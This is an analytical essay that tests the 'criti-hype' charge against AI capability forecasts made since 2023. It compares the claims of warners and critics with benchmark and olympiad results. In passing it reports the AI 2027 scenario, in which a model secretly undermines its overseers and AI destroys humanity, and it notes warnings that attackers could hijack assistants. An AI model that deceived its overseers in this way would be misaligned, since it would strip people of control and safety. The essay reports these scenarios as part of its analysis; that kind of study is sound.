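# The criti-hype charge tested against AI capability progress since 2023

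## What the criti-hype charge says, and which part capability progress can test

Criti-hype is criticism that accepts the exaggerated claims a technology's sellers make about it. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in February 2021 in an online essay, "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". He wrote that such criticism "both feeds and feeds on hype". Since 2023 a number of researchers and journalists have used the word against warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or kill people on a large scale. These critics say the warnings attribute abilities to AI systems that the systems lack, while the people giving the warnings reply that the abilities are arriving. Later events can settle the factual part of this disagreement.

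The systems in question are mostly language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. The same skill lets them answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on such models. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A bar exam with its marking scheme can serve as one. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, and takes many steps to finish a task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term commonly means a system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) with the writer Max Read.

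The early examples of criti-hype had little to do with chatbots. On 2 February 2021, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow applied Vinsel's term on his blog Pluralistic to critics of "surveillance capitalism", the collection of personal data to target advertising. Advertising-technology firms boast that data-mining lets them change people's minds. Some of their critics believe this and warn of mind control, so potential customers hear even from the firms' opponents that the product works. When Barack Obama blamed "the algorithm" for conspiratorial thinking in a speech at Stanford, Doctorow objected on the same blog that talk of brainwashing by machine learning boosts the companies. His 2021 examples already included AI scientists who predict that their own work will cause mass unemployment, and so overpromise while seeming to admit harm. He recommended finding out what the technology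 can and cannot do.

The damage criti-hype does is clearest when the technology does not work at all. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) examines software that is supposed to read emotions from faces. The software depends on a theory that feelings match facial expressions in a uniform way, which psychologists have repeatedly rejected. Senator Jeff Merkley nonetheless worried that governments would use it to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. Sharma argued that a law written to address that worry might ban the software at protests but leave employers and detectives free to use it. The law would also support the makers' claim that their products can detect emotion. Sharma urged campaigners to give up "wishful worries" about a mythical version of a technology and focus on the "actual agonies" the real one causes.

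That argument is strong because it has a strong premise, that no software can read a feeling off a face. If that is true, any fear of accurate software is misplaced. But Sharma conceded that many people in research and industry regard even this obstacle as "a hurdle, not a wall". For language models, the main dispute is whether the obstacles can be overcome.

### The letter of March 2023 and the replies to it

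On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute's founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Fortune (2023) counted it among the most vocal groups calling for more AI regulation. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research, and products already on the market, could continue.

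The letter mixed statements about the present with questions about the future. The signatories wrote that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing in a footnote OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. They also asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

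The letter also cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of ever larger language models, as evidence of AI's risks. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied jointly on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered attention to the risks of "imagined" digital minds. They argued that language that inflates what automated systems can do and describes them as if they were people makes users trust the output too much and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. They listed harms already under way: the exploitation of workers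 and the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

Bender criticized the letter separately in a Twitter thread, pointing out the hype she found in it and suggesting other ways to deal with the risks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommended the thread at the end of their own response, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, the effect on jobs and safety were three of AI's main risks, but argued that in each case the signatories had chosen a speculative version of the problem over the one already hurting people. For instance, the letter warned of floods of machine-made propaganda, but they argued that propaganda is easy to write and hard to spread. They thought a better example of the harm was the news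 site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor used Vinsel's word for what the letter said about jobs. OpenAI had publicised GPT-4's results on professional exams, including the bar exam and the US medical licensing exam, and the signatories had taken the company's account at face value. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that tests designed for people reveal little about how useful a model is in the real world. So the letter, which set out to criticise the careless release of language models, also depicted them "as much more powerful than they really are", and helped the companies by making the companies look like the creators of "otherworldly tools".

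Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. That August, Hanna and Bender responded in a Scientific American opinion article that research and policy should focus on preventing people from using the technology to hurt others now.

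### Four claims inside one charge

The replies of 2023 contain at least four separate claims, and a reader can accept one and reject another.

The overstatement claim is that the warnings exaggerated what AI systems could do at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about exams is part of this claim. A person who passes the bar usually knows a good deal that the exam doesn't cover, so passing is evidence of wider ability. Nobody had shown that this was also true of GPT-4.

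The forecast claim is that the feared abilities are not coming soon, or will not come from training larger language models on more text. In the exchange over the letter, critics more often implied this claim through their tone than argued for it. The DAIR reply called the digital minds "imaginary", and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote of "fever dreams about AGI". Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to a forecast when they wrote that larger models were no longer the main source of new capability, and that new abilities and risks would come mostly from the thousands of applications companies were building the models into. Other critics made more specific predictions, with dates. The overstatement claim and the forecast claim together make up the capability claim.

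The advertising claim is that warnings help companies sell, raise money or gain influence. In one version, outsiders unintentionally do the companies' publicity. This was the complaint against the letter, although the Future of Life Institute sold no AI and its main request was that the sellers stop. In the other version, the sellers themselves give the warnings, as they did on 30 May 2023. A Vice podcast episode about Vinsel's essay put this second version in its title, "Big Tech wants you to think AI will kill us all." Narayanan and Kapoor added that if the danger is bad actors getting hold of a model, a company has a respectable reason to keep the model's workings secret. OpenAI had given that reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4.

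The distraction claim is that warnings about the future draw attention and money away from present harms. The DAIR reply was a little unfair to the letter on this point. It faulted the signatories for ignoring the explosion of synthetic media, though their first question was about propaganda and they had requested the watermarks that the reply endorsed. The complaint does hold for the treatment of data workers and artists, whom the letter did not mention. *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (University of Washington Tech Policy Lab, 2026) reports that Bender was still making both the advertising and the distraction claims to the BBC in May 2026.

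Progress in what AI can do bears directly on only the capability claim. Even if models improve enormously, warnings about them may still have helped the people who issued them attract investors, and may still have displaced news coverage of underpaid workers. Testing the advertising claim would require finding out whether firms that warn raise more money or get friendlier rules than firms that do not, and whether executives say the same things in private. Testing the distraction claim would require data on news coverage, research budgets and legislators' time.

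Capability progress still bears indirectly on the claims about motive and distraction. Some critics infer that the warnings are a sales tactic because they think the danger is imaginary. If the danger turns out to be real, that inference fails, although the sales motive may still exist. Progress also moves the line between future and present harm. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warned in 2023 that attackers could hijack AI assistants, make them shut down other systems, or spread worms through them. They called this a near-term risk because it required no leap in the models' abilities. As those abilities grow, more risks become near-term by that standard, and warning about them no longer distracts from present harm.

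Capability progress does not prove that people who warn about AI are right, either. The fear that AI will escape control rests on assumptions about what AI will be able to do, what it would try to do, and whether people could stop it. If a model did weeks of expert work unaided, that would disprove a critic's claim that no such model was coming, but it would not show whether the model was dangerous.

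### When the advertisement is true

A company that advertises its product as dangerously powerful is boasting, but it may also be right, and testing the product is the way to find out. The company's motive matters only as a reason to want that test and to want someone else to run it. The letter's critics had a strong case on this point, since the evidence for the "human-competitive" claim came from the company that made GPT-4 and from its largest investor.

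If the boast about capability holds up when tested, whether it still counts as hype depends on the definition. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) relies on a definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". By that definition, an accurate claim about ability is not hype, whoever profits from it. The paper also treats human-like descriptions of machines as part of what produces hype, so a company could still report a correct score in misleading words. Under the definition in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a claim about AI performance is hype if it lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support.

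The same warning can be hype under one of these definitions and not under the other. A company might have predicted in 2023, on thin evidence, that its models would soon be able to break into computer networks, and later been proved right. Under the first definition, a critic who repeated the prediction in alarm was not repeating hype, because the prediction was true. Under the second she was, because the evidence was thin when the company made it. The second definition should apply to sceptics too, since a flat claim that AI will never have some ability also needs support. Vinsel's word seems to need the first definition, because the mind-control example works only if advertising software does not in fact control minds.

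### Which system a statement has to face

The fair way to assess this dispute is to judge a 2023 statement about GPT-4 against GPT-4, and a statement about the future against what came later. If the signatories were wrong to call the systems of March 2023 nearly human-competitive, no model released in 2026 makes them right. Likewise, a critic who correctly played down GPT-4's abilities was not necessarily right about its successors.

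Even so, some of the wording from 2023 is hard to test. "Now becoming human-competitive" is partly a report and partly a forecast. "Might eventually" gives no date, so no later evidence can refute it. On the other side, "speculative" has a similar problem, since a risk can be speculative in one year and present in another without anyone having been wrong. "Imaginary" is stronger, but the DAIR reply applied it to "minds", and a higher score on a coding test would not show whether a system has a mind. The reply's objection to describing software as a person could therefore stand however much capabilities improve. Later evidence can confirm or refute only statements that name an ability and give either a time or at least a kind of system that will or will not achieve it.

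Bender (2026) argues that people use the term "AI" for different things, and that definitions tend to fail unless they concern a specific technology. In her account, systems that fold proteins, play chess and translate are separate and purpose-built, and calling them all "AI" creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. This point has less force against GPT-4, since one model took both the bar exam and the medical exam. But it is a good reason to ask which system a speaker has in mind when they claim that AI can or cannot do something.

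## What warners and critics said AI would be able to do

Between 2020 and 2025, warners and critics made many claims about what AI could do or soon would, and later events can test some of these much better than others. Some claims name an ability and a date, while others name an ability or a trend but no date. An undated claim that something will happen can be proven right but never wrong, and the reverse is true of a claim that something will never happen. Other claims are about the nature of the systems, such as whether a language model understands what it writes. Test scores cannot settle these, because two people can accept the same score and disagree about what produced it. Warners and critics have each made claims of all these kinds.

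### Forecasts with a date

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on examples and underlies language models. He left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gathers his interviews from those weeks. In March he told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 or less. When a Twitter user asked him how soon AI would be smarter than a human, he replied on 3 May, "5 to 20 years but without much confidence".

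Hinton was less careful in interviews. In a Guardian interview that Technology Times reprinted, he gave the same range of five to 20 years for AI becoming smarter than humans, but would not rule out a year or two, or a hundred. Later that month he told NPR that it was "maybe only five years away" (KUNC, *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, 2023). Together, these statements allow for almost any date between 2024 and 2123. His tweet is the fairest summary, and it puts the event between 2028 and 2043. Hinton did not specify what counts as smarter than a human.

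In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the field's most persistent critics, quoted this in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, and replied that not a single radiologist had been replaced. But Hinton had predicted that software would read scans better than people, and Marcus was counting jobs. Hospitals could still need all their radiologists even if software read scans better. The spread of a technology into ordinary work, known as diffusion, is separate from what it can do in a test.

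Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page manuscript, on 4 June 2024. Axios (2024) called it a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. Aschenbrenner (2024) thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. In the introduction he also expected superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, by the end of the decade.

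*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, contains the calculation behind the 2027 date. Aschenbrenner began with the four years from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, when the raw computing power used to train a model grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 and better algorithms multiplied its effect by another 10 to 100. He extended both trends to the end of 2027. He thought another hundredfold increase in computing power was very likely and a thousandfold increase plausible, and he expected algorithms to contribute a factor of 10 to 1,000. Together these give a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and he settled on about 100,000. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools and letting it work through a problem in steps. He thought these gains would turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague.

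Researchers can measure most of those factors, at least roughly, but inferring a model's abilities from them is much less precise. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and inferred that another jump of the same size would produce something like an expert with a doctorate. He conceded that such comparisons are "difficult and flawed". He also warned that developers were running out of internet text to train on and that without a new method "we'd plateau", though he expected the laboratories to find one. Two months later, in the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Trent Kannegieter disputed the assumptions behind the 2027 date.

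The phrase "strikingly plausible" also makes the forecast hard to disprove. If no model can do an AI researcher's job at the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner can still maintain that the prospect was plausible in 2024. A smaller prediction was easier to test. He expected models to crack GPQA, a benchmark of doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, within one or two model generations. The best model then scored about 60% on it, and specialists scored about 80%.

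Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026. He could have meant code at Anthropic, at software firms or everywhere. Counting lines would also give a different percentage from counting finished programs, because people throw away some of the code that models write.

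*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company almost month by month. In March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than the best people. The company uses it for AI research, and each model helps build a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. By the end of 2027 this has produced AI that does AI research better than any human, and then superintelligence. A model called Agent-4 secretly undermines the people overseeing it while it prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

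AI 2027 presents its forecast with wide uncertainty. It treats 2027 as the most likely single year, but its median estimates, the dates by which the event was thought as likely as not, are somewhat later. The scenario also combines claims, some of which could prove true and others false. A superhuman coder appearing on time would support the forecast about ability, but it would not show that such a system deceives its makers.

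The critics made fewer dated predictions. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made one at Davos in January 2025, saying that within about five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central component of an AI system. He would be right if language models stalled, but also if something much better replaced them, which would do little to reassure the warners.

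Ed Zitron, whose newsletter is among the most widely cited sources of scepticism about AI, wrote in December 2024 that the products of generative AI had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year". The software engineer Dan Luu quotes the line in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. The claim is easy to check in principle, by giving the products of late 2023 and late 2024 the same tasks.

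### Forecasts without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most alarming forecast but gave no date for it. He responded to the pause letter in TIME on 29 March 2023 with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023). He claimed that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people under present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He did not claim that such a system was close, but wrote that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when" and that a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing.

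Yudkowsky's forecast is about what would happen if a system that nobody has yet built were built, so nothing that has happened since 2023 can refute it. Progress in AI brings such a system closer, but evidence about weaker systems can only make his conclusion more or less believable.

Marcus also gave no date for the wall he warned of, and his warnings predate the Nautilus essay. In a 2018 paper, *Deep Learning*, he wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall", much as he had anticipated in 2012. The 2022 essay cited DeepMind's report that larger models showed faltering gains in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that found bigger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. Marcus concluded that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". In November 2024 he wrote in his newsletter that language models had reached that point.

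Marcus also proposed a remedy: hybrid systems that combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of ordinary software. One of his examples was a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a program built on such rules outscored the best deep-learning entries three to one. This proposal is hard to test because the word "hybrid" covers a lot. He counted AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, because it paired a neural network with conventional search. By that standard, a language model that writes and runs a program to get an answer may also count, in which case its success would support his view.

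On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun made a claim that a single experiment could disprove. Everybody knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text alone would never learn it, even a "GPT-5000". His February 2023 claim that language models are an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI is much harder to check.

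Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose objections to the pause letter focused on present harms, predicted in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They set no deadline, but researchers could test both claims with a controlled contest.

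How much people feared AI did not reliably match how capable they expected it to become. In 2021 researchers introduced MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, and wrote that simply making models bigger would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning. Aschenbrenner quotes them as an example of misplaced pessimism about AI progress, since models were solving half the problems within about a year. The lead author, Dan Hendrycks, went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, which published the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

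### What a system can learn from text

The most careful argument on the critics' side came before ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the text means. They were objecting to colleagues who described language models as understanding text.

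They defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They wrote meaning as a set M of pairs (*e*, *i*), in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, the purpose a speaker can use the expression to convey. Understanding means recovering *i* from *e*. A language model, in their sense, is any system trained only to predict strings of text, so its training data contain expressions but no intents. They argued that nobody can work out how expressions pair with intents from the expressions alone.

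In one thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in similar conversations, and A may be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what a bear or a stick is.

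Bender and Koller answered several objections in advance. They argued that more text would not help, because people constantly say new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. A colleague had pointed out that code on the web includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs, so a model could learn what programs do by reading them. Bender and Koller agreed, but only if the developer had equipped the model to recognise the tests, which they counted as going beyond pure form.

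The reply narrows their conclusion a good deal because ordinary text contains many such pairings. Textbooks print answers after questions, and news sites print captions under photographs. Bender and Koller also said that their argument does not apply to systems trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, and that training on images or interaction might teach some meaning. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further on people's ratings of its answers, and GPT-4 could take images as input. The 2020 argument therefore applies to the chatbots of 2023 only in part, if at all.

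Two of the paper's claims could be tested against evidence. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got answers including seven, six, ten and five. They judged the problem beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM". A model trained only on text prediction that did arithmetic reliably would refute that forecast. Aschenbrenner credits GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, with some very basic arithmetic.

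Bender and Koller also discussed translation systems that researchers had built using only separate collections of text in two languages. They accepted that if such systems matched those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict them. But they added that the right lesson might then be that accurate translation does not require understanding. The same reply could be made about any task, so no score can refute their central thesis. The reply is legitimate because they defined meaning by intents outside language, not by performance. But this means the thesis predicts very little about what a system will be unable to do. If a machine can translate, write software and break into networks without understanding anything, its lack of understanding does not make it safer.

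Warners also make claims of this kind. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had asked GPT-4 how to make all the rooms in his house white within two years if some were blue, some were yellow, and yellow paint faded to white within a year. GPT-4 suggested painting the blue rooms yellow. Hinton concluded that it must understand what fading means, and estimated its reasoning at "an IQ of like 80 or 90". By Bender and Koller's definition, a correct answer does not show understanding. Yudkowsky took neither side, writing that current systems were probably just imitating talk of self-awareness and that the danger did not depend on whether AI is conscious.

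### The statements side by side

The table gives the main statements in order of date. "Nature" marks a claim about what the systems are.

| Who | When | Claim | What would confirm or refute it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | July 2020 | A system trained only on text cannot learn meaning | No score can do either | Nature |
| Bender and Koller | July 2020 | No pure language model can do "three plus five" | Refuted if a text-only model reliably does sums | Undated |
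| LeCun | January 2022 | No text-only model will learn that objects move with the table under them | Refuted if a text-only model reliably answers such questions | Undated |
| Marcus, in Nautilus | March 2022 | Scaling may be near diminishing returns | Confirmed if much larger models barely improve in truthfulness and reasoning; weakened if they keep improving | Undated |
| Yudkowsky | March 2023 | Superhuman AI, built as things stand, would most likely kill everyone | Testable only once somebody builds it | Undated |
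| Hinton | May 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Refuted if none exists by May 2043, given an agreed test | Dated |
| Hinton | May 2023 | GPT-4 has common sense and can reason | Correct answers do not settle it | Nature |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Models plausibly able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Confirmed if models carry research projects from start to finish by the end of 2027 | Dated |
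| Zitron, quoted by Luu | December 2024 | AI products stuck for over a year | Refuted if late-2024 products clearly beat late-2023 ones on the same tasks | Dated |
| LeCun | January 2025 | Within about five years, nobody sensible builds AI systems around language models | The design of the leading systems in 2030 | Dated |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in 3–6 months, nearly all in 12 | The measured share of new code in September 2025 and March 2026 | Dated |
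| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superhuman coder, then superintelligence, in 2027 | An AI that outperforms the best programmers on real projects by the stated months | Dated |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | AI will not clearly beat trained people at political forecasting or at persuading people against their interests | Refuted by a win in a controlled contest | Undated |

Most of the critics' undated claims are that AI will never do a given thing, which one success can refute, while most of the warners' are that AI will do it, which no failure can refute. Counting only refuted undated claims would therefore make the critics look worse than they are, so a fair count also has to include the warners' predictions whose dates passed without the event.

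### Critics who predicted no ceiling

Many critics of the warnings do not belong in the table, because they never claimed that AI would stop improving. On the day of the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that 2023 had seen "a leap forward in AI capabilities", and granted that this had perhaps raised the chance of a future system going rogue and wiping out humanity. They objected to calling this risk a global priority when people were already using AI to gather power and wealth, and when "rogue humans" with AI's help would be a danger long before rogue machines.

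Their argument does depend on timing, though. They thought most of the signatories believed that runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate, so they concluded that the nearer harms should come first. They wrote that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. Rapid progress would therefore weaken their reason for putting the nearer harms first, though it would not contradict anything they forecast.

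The Distributed AI Research Institute's reply to the pause letter and the essay by Hanna and Bender that August also do not list things AI will never do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor set limits on how good AI might eventually become at forecasting and persuasion, but set few other limits. They expected AI to take decades to transform the economy, mainly because organisations adopt new technology slowly.

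### Misquotations on both sides

"Stochastic parrot" is probably the most misused phrase in the dispute. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors used it in 2021 for a system that strings together linguistic forms according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. The phrase describes how a model produces text, not which tasks it will fail. Some people treat a model's good exam result as a refutation, and others cite the phrase as proof that a model cannot pass. Both treat a description of how a model works as a forecast of what it can do. The confusion is understandable, because Bender and Koller did expect the octopus in their thought experiment to give itself away eventually. Their claim grew out of a Twitter argument in 2018 and has met with "outright confusion" since, according to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*.

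Marcus also complains of being misread. A reader of his newsletter contrasted the title of his 2022 essay with GPT-4, which came out a year later and was a clear advance on GPT-3. Marcus maintained that he had meant deep learning would not deliver AGI, and he told Communications of the ACM the same. He is right that the text is more cautious than the title, and that a better model does not refute a claim about AGI. But the essay also claimed that scaling was faltering on reasoning and common sense, and testing that claim against later models does not misrepresent him.

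Headline writers have also misquoted the warners. Hinton objected on Twitter to a CBC headline that quoted him as saying AI could wipe out humans and that in the meantime "there's money to be made". He had said the first part, but a journalist had said the second. The misattributed remark would have supported the view that the warnings are advertising.

Yudkowsky's article does not predict when AI will kill anyone, so humanity's survival so far does not disprove his forecast. He wanted an international ban on large training runs, with governments "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum post with extracts from the article, argued over whether this was a call for pre-emptive strikes. He proposed airstrikes as a way to enforce a future treaty, including against countries that had not signed it, and did not call for any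 in 2023.

Zitron's sentence about amber was literally about products. Luu combined it with a similar remark from January 2026, that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", and inferred that on Zitron's account AI's abilities had not changed since December 2023. Luu allowed that Zitron might have been speaking loosely. A product can stay much the same while the model inside it improves, so the 2024 sentence is a weaker claim about ability than Luu's inference suggests. This distinction doesn't apply to the 2026 remark, which is about the models themselves.

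## Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts about AI included a probability or a figure, and enough time has passed to score them. The largest batch comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 to collect forecasts on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, and 89 experts. They worked through four stages of discussion, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Answers were final after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they show what informed people expected before the public argument about AI began.

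By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on MATH (high-school competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). In July 2025 AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group gave these outcomes.

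| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster has to spread 100% over all the possible scores, so a low probability on one particular score is not damning in itself. But the four errors all ran in the same direction. They were not independent, since each question depended on how fast AI was improving, and a forecaster who misjudged that would probably miss all four.

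The participants expected far more progress in green technology than there was, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

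Individual forecasters in both groups generally did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the existing trend. The institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. This gives some support to people who forecast AI by extending trends, as Aschenbrenner did, though only for quantities that somebody measures.

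The institute also checked whether people who worried more about long-term risks forecast better. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of how likely various disasters were by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the tournament gives no reason to trust the more worried participants more or less than the others. However, the accuracy score measured general forecasting skill, because it combined questions on AI, bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons. Someone could lose accuracy on questions such as the price of hydrogen and still understand AI well.

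Forecasters in other contests also underestimated progress before and after 2022. Between 2021 and 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks with the actual results. Superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best. By the second year machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

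Three years after ChatGPT, experts were still underestimating AI progress on at least one hard test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Most of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. In one round, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites results that came out after the survey closed, including one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

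These results count against the charge's claim that warnings rest on inflated expectations, at least as far as test scores go. In 2022, forecasters with good records and a reason to be accurate expected much less progress than occurred. But the panel's experts may still be right that superintelligence is not imminent, since higher scores on programming problems don't settle that question.

### The olympiad bet

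In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed online about how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano (2022) set out the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They were forecasting whether an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem and perhaps 20% to a bronze or silver medal.

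Yudkowsky won. Christiano had said in comments on the Manifold betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would judge the matter on the 2025 contest alone. That July, Google and OpenAI announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A commenter on Christiano's original post noted that the market had settled as a yes "with Paul confirming". But both models failed on the sixth problem, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule, so his most confident prediction held up.

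The bet was closer to a test of whether people can foresee AI progress. It could not settle the dispute between warners and critics, because both men were warners. Christiano thought they had "clear enough pictures of the future" to justify being surprised by a gold medal, and that losing would suggest he was overconfident. He said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

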